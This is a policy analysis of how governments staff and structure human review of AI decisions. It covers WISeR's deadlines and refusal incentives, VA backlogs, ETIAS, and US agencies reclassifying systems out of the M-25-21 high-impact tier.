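The Pentagon has a shortage of staff who oversee AI systems and policy. Its Responsible AI Division helps the armed services assess, test and monitor AI systems, and also tries to speed up adoption. The division's staff don't check individual outputs, such as a target that software has picked out of a video, so the size of the division doesn't directly measure how many people do.

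A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI posts at the Pentagon, including an AI ethicist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, reports that only three were filled in February 2026, by which time the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also gives the staffing figure. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the findings.

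The Army, Navy and other parts of the department do most of the practical oversight of their own systems, with their own staff. The three people in the central division write guidance and help them coordinate, so the ratio of 378 uses to three people doesn't measure their caseload.

The shortage can still affect review gates indirectly. Someone has to decide which systems need a reviewer, how to test them and what their operators should know, and a three-person team will get to fewer of these questions. By April 2026 the Pentagon hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. Its coordinating council also didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department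 agreed to both.

### Letting the queue grow

An agency can also keep the full check and make people wait. VA did this after August 2010, when it began to presume that certain diseases were connected to Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces used in Vietnam. Thomas says the change left VA with 260,000 new and previously refused claims to decide. VA counts a claim as backlogged after 125 days, and by March 2013 about 611,000 claims were backlogged. It then reduced the backlog with measures that included mandatory overtime.

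Waiting leaves the decision open, so a later reviewer can still get it right. But it harms everyone in the queue, including people with simple claims. It also does the agency more political damage than a hidden fall in quality, because anyone can count a backlog. This may be why a growing queue often leads to automation. Canada's model for recalculating unemployment benefits began as a response to a backlog, and VA's current tools began partly for the same reason.

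Speeding up one stage can also move the queue to another. In July 2026 VA had about 600,000 pending claims, 80% of them in the evidence-gathering stage. If AI collects that evidence faster, files will reach the examiners faster. Unless each file also takes less time to decide, VA will need more examiners, at least until it has cleared those claims. The growth in higher-level reviews may be the same effect one stage later, with veterans who got a quick first decision now waiting for a second.

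Some agencies can't let cases wait indefinitely because their programmes have deadlines. One example is Medicare's WISeR, which uses AI to help screen requests for certain treatments.

### Restricting the system

The remaining option is to make the system do less, so that the available staff can check its output. Michigan did this when it stopped MiDAS from making fraud findings on its own. Australia did it in November 2019, when the department stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. Both governments acted only after years of complaints and under pressure from the courts.

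The Australian Government later accepted all 56 of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. Holmes had proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek a review and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. She also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would make another Robodebt easier to spot, but they don't require an agency to hire enough people before it increases the number of cases fiftyfold.

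From the start, VA's death-benefit system has been able to grant claims but not refuse them. This reserves reviewers' time for families who might otherwise get nothing. The same restriction would have prevented the worst harm in both Robodebt and MiDAS, where software generated accusations. But a grant can still start from the wrong date or leave out an extra allowance, and a family that has just received good news may not check.

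An agency can also limit how much work it takes on. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, said at the October conference that staff often propose more AI experiments than her team can take, because the team gives each one a lot of support. Turning down an experiment is much easier than turning down benefit claims, but a benefits agency could delay extending a tool to new kinds of claim until it has trained enough people to check them.

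VA, by contrast, plans to extend Automated Decision Support to more conditions and types of claim, and the administration's 2027 budget proposes $130 million for automation and AI in veterans' benefits. Agencies usually buy these systems to handle more work with the same staff or fewer, so restricting their use gives up some of that benefit. Moving a system to a lower risk tier can look more attractive, because it reduces the required review and lets the system keep running at full volume.

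## What do deadlines do to human review?

Many agencies can't let a queue of unreviewed outputs grow, because a contract, rule or internal target sets a deadline for each review. Such a commitment is called a service-level agreement (SLA). It protects people from waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. If the team has too much work, some outputs will still be unreviewed at the deadline, and the SLA should specify what happens to them.

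### What the clock measures

Two offices that promise a decision in three days can make people wait very different lengths of time. If a request arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday, an office that counts 72 hours has until Monday evening, while one that counts working days has until Wednesday. An office that starts the clock only when it assigns the file to a reviewer can leave the file unassigned for a month and still report that it took three days.

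The SLA also has to specify whether the clock pauses while the office waits for documents. Suppose a caseworker asks for a missing payslip on day two, the claimant takes ten days to send it, and the caseworker decides a day later. With a pause, the recorded time is three days, although the claimant waited 13. Pausing is fair when the office can't decide without the payslip, but it also gives a busy reviewer a reason to ask for one more document.

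The end point needs a definition too. A reviewer may decide on Monday, the letter may go out on Thursday and the money may arrive a week later. If the clock stops at the decision, the figures omit the rest of the delay.

Even a well-defined deadline can distort the order in which staff handle cases. Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a day, receives 100 new ones a day and has 100 that are already late. If its manager reports the share of decisions made on time, the office can score 100% by doing the new cases first, but staff will never get to the late ones. Publishing the age of the oldest open case would reveal this neglect and take little work.

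### When the time runs out

An SLA can apply one of four rules to an output that nobody has reviewed in time.

| Rule on expiry | What happens to the output | Who bears the error or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Default release | It goes out unreviewed | The claimant if it is a wrong refusal, the agency if it is a wrong payment |
| Default hold | It waits | The claimant, unless a current benefit continues in the meantime |
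| Escalation | A senior reviewer takes it | People whose cases the senior reviewer puts aside |
| Transfer to manual handling | Staff ignore the output and decide from the file | Everyone else in the manual queue |

Releasing an output by default when its review deadline passes is tolerable if the output grants something and the agency can absorb the mistakes. Even then, the agency may later demand the money back from a claimant who has spent it. Default release is much harder to defend for refusals and accusations, because the person affected has to notice the error and fight it. An agency could therefore release approvals that miss the deadline and hold refusals that do. But holding a refusal leaves the person without an answer or a decision to appeal.

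Escalation and manual handling need spare staff when the office has none, even though they look safer. In the invented benefits office, seven reviewers could check 350 of the 400 letters that arrived each day. Writing the other 50 by hand, at half an hour each, would take 25 hours, or the whole checking day of five reviewers.

### WISeR's three days

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has mostly paid for treatment without making doctors get approval first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began to change this in six states with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers a short list of treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, a private technology company uses AI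 and clinicians to judge whether a request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company should "typically" issue a decision within three days of receiving the request. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS calls this a 72-hour turnaround time and threatens corrective action against companies that miss it.

Doctors can wait longer than the company's 72 hours, which don't include the time Medicare's regional claims contractors take to pass requests on. To get paid, doctors also need a tracking number, which CMS says can take 24 to 36 hours to create. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some Arizona doctors got authorisation but had their claims refused because the number didn't exist yet.

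Urgent requests have a two-day target. The company must first consult a clinician on whether waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery, so each request for urgency takes time from clinicians, who may be scarce. CMS expects few such requests because the pilot excludes emergency care.

The guide doesn't provide for pausing the clock. If a request lacks evidence, the company can refuse it, and the doctor can send it again as often as necessary. Each new request starts a new three-day clock. If a basic detail such as the patient's Medicare number is missing, the company can dismiss the request without any medical review. If a request goes through three rounds of three days each, with a week between rounds while the hospital finds documents, the patient could wait 23 days without the company missing a deadline.

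CMS's guide sets no automatic outcome for a request that the company hasn't answered after three days, so in practice the request stays on hold and the patient waits. The doctor can't restart the three-day period by filing again, because the company may dismiss a duplicate of a pending request. The doctor can treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, but the company then reviews the claim before payment. The doctor has 45 days to supply medical records for that review, and Medicare denies the claim if they don't arrive.

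CMS can still penalise the company by requiring a corrective action plan, withholding payment or ending the contract, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. These threats are useful, but they don't produce a decision on a request that is already late.

Innovaccer, the pilot's company in Ohio, planned to approve requests by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of them. EFF reports that Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Since CMS wouldn't postpone the launch, Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software worked, because "auto-affirming is the only path available". Under that rule, Medicare would pay for any unnecessary procedures that doctors requested, and some patients would undergo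 them. Ohio doctors still complained of long delays. PYMNTS reports that the company's online portal didn't fully work for weeks, and automatic approval doesn't help doctors who can't submit their requests.

### Refusals need a clinician, and they pay

A licensed clinician must review every refusal in WISeR. Approvals don't need one, and CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. If clinicians are scarce, this is a sensible way to use them, since a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain and a wrong approval mostly costs Medicare money. But because approvals can skip clinician review, a company can also speed up by approving more.

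The companies' pay gives them the opposite incentive. A company earns nothing for an approval and 25% of the estimated saving for a refusal. CMS first reduces the estimate by the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying in 2025, then adjusts the payment for quality, which includes accuracy and timeliness. A company keeps the full amount if it scores at least 85% on quality, 95% if it scores between 60% and 84%, and 90% if it scores lower.

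If a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the earlier denial rate was 10%, refusing it earns the company $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25, or $225. The worst possible quality score reduces this to $202.50. The company gets nothing if the doctor wins on resubmission within 120 days or on appeal.

If a clinician's review costs the company $50 (an invented figure), refusing is profitable on average whenever the refusal has more than a 22% chance of standing. The worst quality score raises that threshold only to 25%, so the quality adjustment does little to discourage doubtful refusals. Losing the whole payment after a successful challenge discourages them more, but only if doctors and patients challenge the refusal. CMS also points out that companies pay to process every resubmission and that it audits their decisions. The example leaves out both, so the real incentive to refuse is weaker than in the example,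 but it remains.

The approval figures don't show whether companies refuse too many requests. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. PYMNTS reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had initially failed. That high rate would strongly suggest that the physicians weren't just confirming refusals, although some doctors may have supplied better paperwork before the review. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cautions that the Texas figures come from a short period in one state.

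#### Exempting reliable doctors

CMS also planned to reduce the workload by exempting reliable providers, starting in July 2026. A doctor or hospital qualifies with at least ten requests and a 90% approval rate over a period of up to a year. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the company can ask for records on up to ten claims a year to check whether the provider still deserves it.

Ten requests are a small sample. If a doctor's requests deserve approval 80% of the time, the doctor still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. The exemption may also save less clinician time than it seems to, because providers with a 90% approval rate mostly send requests that software could approve. The requests that need a clinician come disproportionately from other providers. The exemption probably helps the exempt doctors most, since they no longer have to fill in the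 forms.

### What happened to the deadlines

The best-known figures on delay come from the *Snapshot Report*, published in April 2026 by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, an opponent of the pilot. It found that responses at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections. A Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that had taken about two weeks now took four to eight weeks.

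Cantwell's report gives the urgent standard as one day, while CMS's guide gives two. The report's table also lists one day and three days as approval times before WISeR, but its text presents the same numbers as CMS's standards for WISeR. The report calls the 15 to 20 days both a response time and an approval time. If the hospitals counted from the first request to the final approval, the figure could include several rounds, each with its own time limit. Still, 15 days is so far beyond either standard that these problems don't account for the whole delay.

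CMS's own records support the complaint. EFF found internal status reports showing that companies missed the 72-hour target on a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, the company hadn't sent any decision letters.

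The delays don't prove that the companies had too few clinicians. Zyter, the Arizona company, said its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. Cantwell's office reports that in Washington only the hospital employee who had submitted a request could see updates on it, so the request could stall when that employee was away. More clinicians wouldn't fix a missing letter or a badly designed portal. To find out whether a shortage of clinicians caused the delays, CMS would need to know when each request reached a clinician, when the clinician finished, and how many clinicians were working.

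Virtix told KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, that challenges were to be expected in a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour requirement. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this an early test of whether CMS can oversee such companies. CMS also threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and postponed two of the treatments to allow more time to prepare.

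It is harder to say whether the companies have become faster. Zyter said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February, but the released records mostly cover the first few months. House Democrats asked for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

The WISeR pilot is still running. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it in June, but that bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot in place. Hanson reports that this law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop the pilot. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

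### Deadlines at Europe's borders

ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, divides its deadline among the people who have to act. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases and a set of risk indicators, and will issue the authorisation automatically if nothing matches. Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, a central unit has 12 hours to check whether a match concerns the applicant. If it does, or if doubt remains, a national office handles the application manually.

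The applicant should get a decision within 96 hours of submitting a complete application. If the national office asks for more documents, the applicant has ten days to send them, and the office then has another 96 hours. As in WISeR, a request for documents gives the reviewer a new deadline, but the regulation also limits the applicant's time to respond. The national office has to assess each person individually and may not refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator.

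Sometimes the national office must consult another country, which has 60 hours to reply. If it doesn't reply in time, the regulation counts that as a positive opinion. This is a limited default release, because the national office still has to make the decision. If the central unit uses its full 12 hours and the other country its full 60, the national office has 24 of the 96 hours left. Missing the 96-hour deadline doesn't lead to automatic authorisation under the regulation, so the traveller would normally have to keep waiting.

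After several postponements, the EU announced that ETIAS would launch in the last quarter of 2026 and that travellers could still enter without an authorisation for at least six months after that. ETIAS therefore has no track record to compare with WISeR's.

Under a 2016 EU directive on airline passenger data, national units compare booking records with police databases and risk criteria to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must individually review every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The unit is supposed to assess passengers before they arrive or depart, so the flight schedule acts as the deadline, although the directive doesn't give reviewers a set number of hours. A match that nobody has reviewed by then stays with the unit by default, which protects the passenger but risks the police missing someone they wanted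 to stop.

In its 2020 review of the directive, the European Commission reported that automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that units passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, reviewers dropped about 4,800 of about 5,900 matches. The EU's Court of Justice, ruling on the directive in 2022, said that at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. It told governments to give reviewers clear and precise rules for checking matches.

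These figures are good evidence that the reviewers did more than approve what the software found. Without the reviewers, the police would have received more than five times as many names, most of them wrong. The figures don't show how many genuine suspects the reviewers dropped, or how many of the remaining 1,100 were worth police attention.

### A fast decision can still be wrong

If an agency answers every request within three days and counts every request, people know how long they will wait and no hidden backlog builds up. But a clinician can meet that deadline by reading the file for ten minutes or by clicking "refuse" after ten seconds. The patent examiners' records suggest that people search less when they have less time per case, so an agency that meets its target by shortening each check may be making worse decisions.

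An overall on-time rate can also hide delays in human review. Suppose software approves 620 of 1,000 requests on the day they arrive, and the other 380 go to clinicians, who finish half of them within three days. The company's on-time rate is 81%, although half the requests that needed a person were late. If the company loosened the software's criteria so that it approved another 100 requests automatically, the rate would rise even if the clinicians worked no faster.

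Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Cantwell's report, asked for a steroid injection for severe back pain. WISeR refused it on 4 March, more than three weeks after the first application, and approved it on 30 March. If the company had refused within three days, it would have met its target, but if the reversal had still taken 26 days, Edgerly would have waited about four weeks for an injection that Medicare agreed to cover.

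## What happens when an agency reclassifies an AI system or waives a safeguard?

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, presumes that certain kinds of system are high-impact. An agency can determine that one of these systems doesn't meet the definition, and none of the memorandum's safeguards for high-impact AI then apply to it. The agency can also keep the high-impact label and waive particular safeguards. US agencies have made more than a hundred such determinations and hardly any waivers.

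### The high-impact definition

OMB's definition has two parts. The AI's output has to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has to have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
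- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include ruling on benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services, recognising faces for law enforcement, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, and hiring or disciplining federal staff.

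The wording of the list could let an agency skip the written determination. The list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in these areas, so an agency could argue that OMB never presumed a supporting tool to be high-impact, and then label the tool "not high-impact." OMB probably didn't intend this, since the memorandum elsewhere describes uses in these categories as "automatically presumed" high-impact.

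### Determinations, waivers and pilots

The memorandum also has an exemption for pilot programs, which the table compares with determinations and waivers. The seven safeguards are testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to review and appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
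| Test | The system doesn't meet the high-impact definition | The safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Limited scale and duration, with a chance to opt in or out when possible |
| Who decides | "An appropriate agency official" | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | The chief AI officer certifies it |
| Written record | Documentation sent to the chief AI officer | A determination based on a risk assessment of that system in its context | A centrally tracked certification |
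| Safeguards lifted | All seven | Only the ones named | All seven, though the agency should apply them where practicable |
| Later checks | The chief AI officer may revisit it at any time | Yearly certification, and reassessment after significant changes | None specified |
| Published | A summary with reasons | A summary with reasons | No separate summary |

Reclassifying an AI system lifts more safeguards than a waiver does and takes less work. The official who reclassifies it only has to notify the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the documentation if it asks. For a waiver, the chief AI officer has to report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. An agency that could plausibly do either has good reason to reclassify, which may be part of why waivers are so rare.

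OMB has also given clearer instructions for publishing waivers. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. Even when an agency withholds a system from its public list, it must publish how many systems have waivers and how many safeguards it has waived for each. The guidance has no matching instructions for determinations. Its list of inventory fields doesn't include the reason for a determination, though some agencies give one anyway.

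An office without enough reviewers might ask for a waiver of human oversight, arguing that checking every output would stop payments and so be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB neither accepts nor rules out that argument. The chief AI officer would have to put it in writing and normally publish it, so the public would at least learn that the office lacked reviewers.

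M-25-21 also doesn't say whether a waiver ends if the chief AI officer misses the required yearly certification. By contrast, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) limited waivers to a year unless the agency renewed them, so a waiver would lapse if officials did nothing.

The pilot exemption makes sense for a real trial, because an agency can't learn how a tool performs without trying it. But OMB doesn't limit how many users a pilot can have or how long it can last. Agencies have to fill in the inventory's safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact systems, so moving a system back to "pilot" exempts it from both the safeguards and the duty to report on them.

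### What makes an output a principal basis

OMB doesn't define "principal basis", although the Biden administration's rules used the phrase before M-25-21 did. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued then that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision. If an official refuses a loan because of a fraud score and a missing tax return, the score could be a principal basis without being the main one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) quotes the test as "the principal basis" instead of "a principal basis", which would be much easier for an agency to avoid.

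Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she says this is a much easier line to draw. This test is easier to apply, but it would also cover a search box that an official used once to find a file.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, made the fullest official attempt to explain the phrase in August 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies on which hiring tools are high-impact. OPM, which Scott Kupor directs, consulted OMB, but the memo gives OPM's views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

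To determine whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, OPM looks at what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, OPM thinks the output generally isn't a principal basis. The official's own review has to supply the justification, so having a human present isn't enough.

OPM applies this to a tool that screens résumés and summarises how each applicant meets the job's requirements. The tool is presumed high-impact. It can lose that status if the official reviews the applicant's whole package, not just the summary, and justifies the decision from the underlying documents. The official should also be able to reach the same result from those documents alone. But if officials in practice approve the tool's outputs without that review, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact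 "notwithstanding the nominal review step".

OPM says in the memo that an agency should treat a tool as high-impact if an official records the AI's reason for rejecting an applicant without checking it against the application. The same applies if the official can't trace a score back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, even if the official certifies the score. A tool that looks for missing paperwork before a job offer can stay in the lower tier, but someone has to verify any flag that could lose the applicant the job. The official also may not treat the absence of a flag as a substitute for a required certification.

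This is a better test than asking whether a person clicked "approve", but it is harder to pass than it looks because the official has usually seen the AI's answer before reading the file. In the medical experiments, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggested rating was wrong. An official might sincerely but wrongly believe that they would have reached the same result alone. The agency could check this by having a few officials decide the same applications without the summaries, but OPM doesn't ask for such a comparison.

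### A tier that depends on the reviewer's time

Under OPM's test, a system's tier depends partly on how its users behave. If the agency gives officials too little time to review the system's outputs, the system can move into the high-impact tier even if its software hasn't changed.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 job applications, and reading one whole package takes 15 minutes. Independent review of them all would take 250 hours, while reading only the AI's summaries, at two minutes each, would take about 33. If the office has 100 hours of staff time, it can give each application six minutes, and officials will probably read the summary and glance at a document or two. The office's paperwork may still describe a full independent review, but the AI's summaries are likely to be a principal basis for many of the decisions. If they are, the determination is wrong, although it may have been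 right when the official signed it.

The summaries could still save officials some time by pointing them to the right page. But if the summaries replaced most of the reading, they would undermine the reason for the lower tier.

The change could easily go unnoticed. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems, and the determination removes that duty. But OPM's model wording commits the agency to revisiting the determination if testing or audits show that the review isn't working as documented. For résumé screening, OPM also makes sampling and quality checks a condition of the lower tier. These are good conditions, but the agency itself decides whether it has met them. An agency that relies on human review to lower a system's tier should have to show regularly how many cases officials reviewed, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the AI.

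### What agencies have done

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses in OMB's 2025 inventory high-impact. They put another 110 in a separate class for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be. These figures come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file. GovExec also reports 445 high-impact uses, but it counts 56 reporting agencies, while the register and Brookings count 41.

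The number of high-impact uses varies widely by department. Veterans Affairs has 215 and Justice has 114, while Health and Human Services has two out of its 447 uses. One of the health department's tools, ACF Horizons, extracts data from scanned notices about migrant families whom the government has separated. The department had called it "safety-impacting" under the Biden rules. FedScoop reported that in the new inventory, the department called the tool narrowly focused and said its outputs weren't a principal basis for any relevant decision. That may be right, but a wrong name or date in such a record could delay finding a child's parent.

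Brookings compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the riskier ones in the high-impact tier, downgraded 32 and upgraded eight, so most systems stayed in the same tier when the rules changed. The downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency relied on the principal-basis test. The comparison leaves out new systems and any that an agency had renamed.

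#### Changes around the April deadline

Several agencies changed the labels on their AI systems around 3 April 2026, the deadline for applying the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency moved an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact systems from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which also took them outside the requirements. It did, though, fill in the safeguard fields for its other 90 deployed high-impact systems.

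The Copilot changes look reasonable. A general office assistant drafts and summarises, and OMB's reporting guidance treats first drafts and report summaries as common uses that agencies can usually report together. An employee could still use Copilot to help make a serious decision, but that use would need its own assessment.

The timing still raises doubts, because a deadline gives an agency a reason to correct a mistaken label and also a reason to drop a label whose requirements it isn't ready to meet. An outsider can't tell which happened without an explanation. None of the agencies cited a shortage of reviewers, and the inventories don't record staffing, so there is no good evidence that a shortage caused any of these downgrades.

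FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies to use a waiver. It waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool wouldn't have needed a waiver.

#### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used determinations particularly often. In January 2026 it listed 51 active systems as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). That is nearly one determination for every high-impact system, compared with about one for every four across the government. Some of the difference arises because much of the department's work falls into categories presumed to be high-impact.

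DHS's reason for most of the 46 was that the AI only supports a decision. One of them is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS said its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses put into a standard format, and weren't a principal basis for action against anyone. But immigration officers use ELITE to map "potential deportation targets" in an area, according to a news report quoted in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). If that map determines which homes officers visit, a wrong address could send them to the wrong family.

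DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes in both directions:

| System | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact to determined not high-impact; safeguard entries erased | None |
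| Consular Consolidated Database (used by officers screening visa applications) | High-impact to determined not high-impact | It works as an advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine (airport security screening) | Raised to high-impact; safeguard entries added | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | Deployed to pilot; safeguard entries erased | None |

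Tom Bowman, a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". He was most troubled by the traveller identity tool, because border officials had filled in its safeguard entries and then deleted them. DHS may have erased them because the fields no longer applied. But keeping the old answers would have taken no effort and would have let readers judge the downgrade for themselves.

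An agency's reason for reclassifying a system doesn't prove that the decision is right either. The consular database uses facial recognition to help detect visa fraud. Calling it "advanced search" is fair if it returns a list of possible matches and an officer compares each photograph carefully, but not if the officer usually accepts the top match.

DHS said the licence-plate tool had been in operation since September 2025, so it is hard to see why the agency reclassified it as a pilot the following summer. An agency can properly scale back a deployed system to a small trial, but DHS didn't say whether it had done so. The entries it erased had all read "in progress".

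A high-impact label doesn't guarantee that safeguards are in place. Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to match faces and fingerprints against government records, kept the label. In January, about eight months after officers began using it, Immigration and Customs Enforcement still hadn't finished the impact assessment or set up a way to appeal. But the label made these gaps visible, because the agency had to report on each safeguard.

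### Is an alert ever just an alert?

Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, thinks DHS's usual reason is mistaken. She argues that nobody can review an AI output independently after seeing it, because the system has already selected and framed the information, and whatever the official does next is partly based on that output.

This goes too far as a reading of M-25-21, under which the output must be a principal basis for the decision, not just an influence on it. Reviewers sometimes resist advice, as the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment did. Froude also writes as if DHS had kept all its immigration enforcement tools out of the high-impact tier, but Mobile Fortify is in it.

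Froude's best example doesn't depend on the psychology. DHS uses surveillance towers that scan the border and alert agents when they detect something likely to be a person. DHS says the towers aren't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. DHS could fairly answer that any arrest depends on what the agents find when they get there, but that doesn't address the decision to send them. Froude argues that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety.

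OMB's list of high-impact uses supports her. OMB presumes that "detection of fraudulent use" of government services is high-impact, along with the identification of criminal suspects. Tools for these jobs normally produce flags or possible matches, and someone else takes any action. If an alert could never be a principal basis for that action, OMB would have had little reason to list these uses.

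The same disagreement came up at the Small Business Administration. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general criticised it for having no process to identify high-impact systems. The agency had left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers said it wasn't, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency agreed to create a process for identifying such systems. Even a high-impact pilot could have been exempt from the safeguards if it was small enough and the chief AI officer certified it.

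### When the label is too broad

Agencies can also make the opposite mistake. Explaining OPM's August memo, Adam Starr, the agency's chief information officer, wrote that too many agencies assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes him as calling such agencies "overly cautious". Starr's argument in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* starts from the premise that the government owes applicants and taxpayers faster hiring.

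He has a good case for some tools. An AI system that drafts a job advertisement doesn't reject anyone, and a specialist has to approve the text before the agency uses it. A tool that calculates average hiring times from completed cases doesn't affect pending applications. Requiring an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and continuous monitoring for each of these would occupy skilled staff who could be checking riskier systems. The Labor Department's only high-impact system removes personal information from documents. It could do harm if it missed a name, but it seems an odd place to spend the most effort.

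The case is much weaker for tools that assess individual applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarise a candidate and recommend a decision without being subject to the safeguards. He pointed out, as OPM's memo does, that agencies can still use tools labelled "high-impact". OPM's conditions partly answer his objection, because a recommendation that officials merely ratify stays in the high-impact tier. But the agency that wants to use the tool also judges whether its officials are reviewing properly. Keeping the safeguards seems safer for a tool that can end someone's application, especially in an office already short of time.

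### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exit from its list of high-risk uses. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list isn't high-risk if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
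- it improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished draft
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents

A system with a use on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as work performance or reliability. This is the biggest difference from M-25-21. An American agency can take a résumé-scoring tool out of the high-impact tier by having officials review each application independently, but a European agency generally can't, because scoring applicants is profiling however carefully someone reviews the scores.

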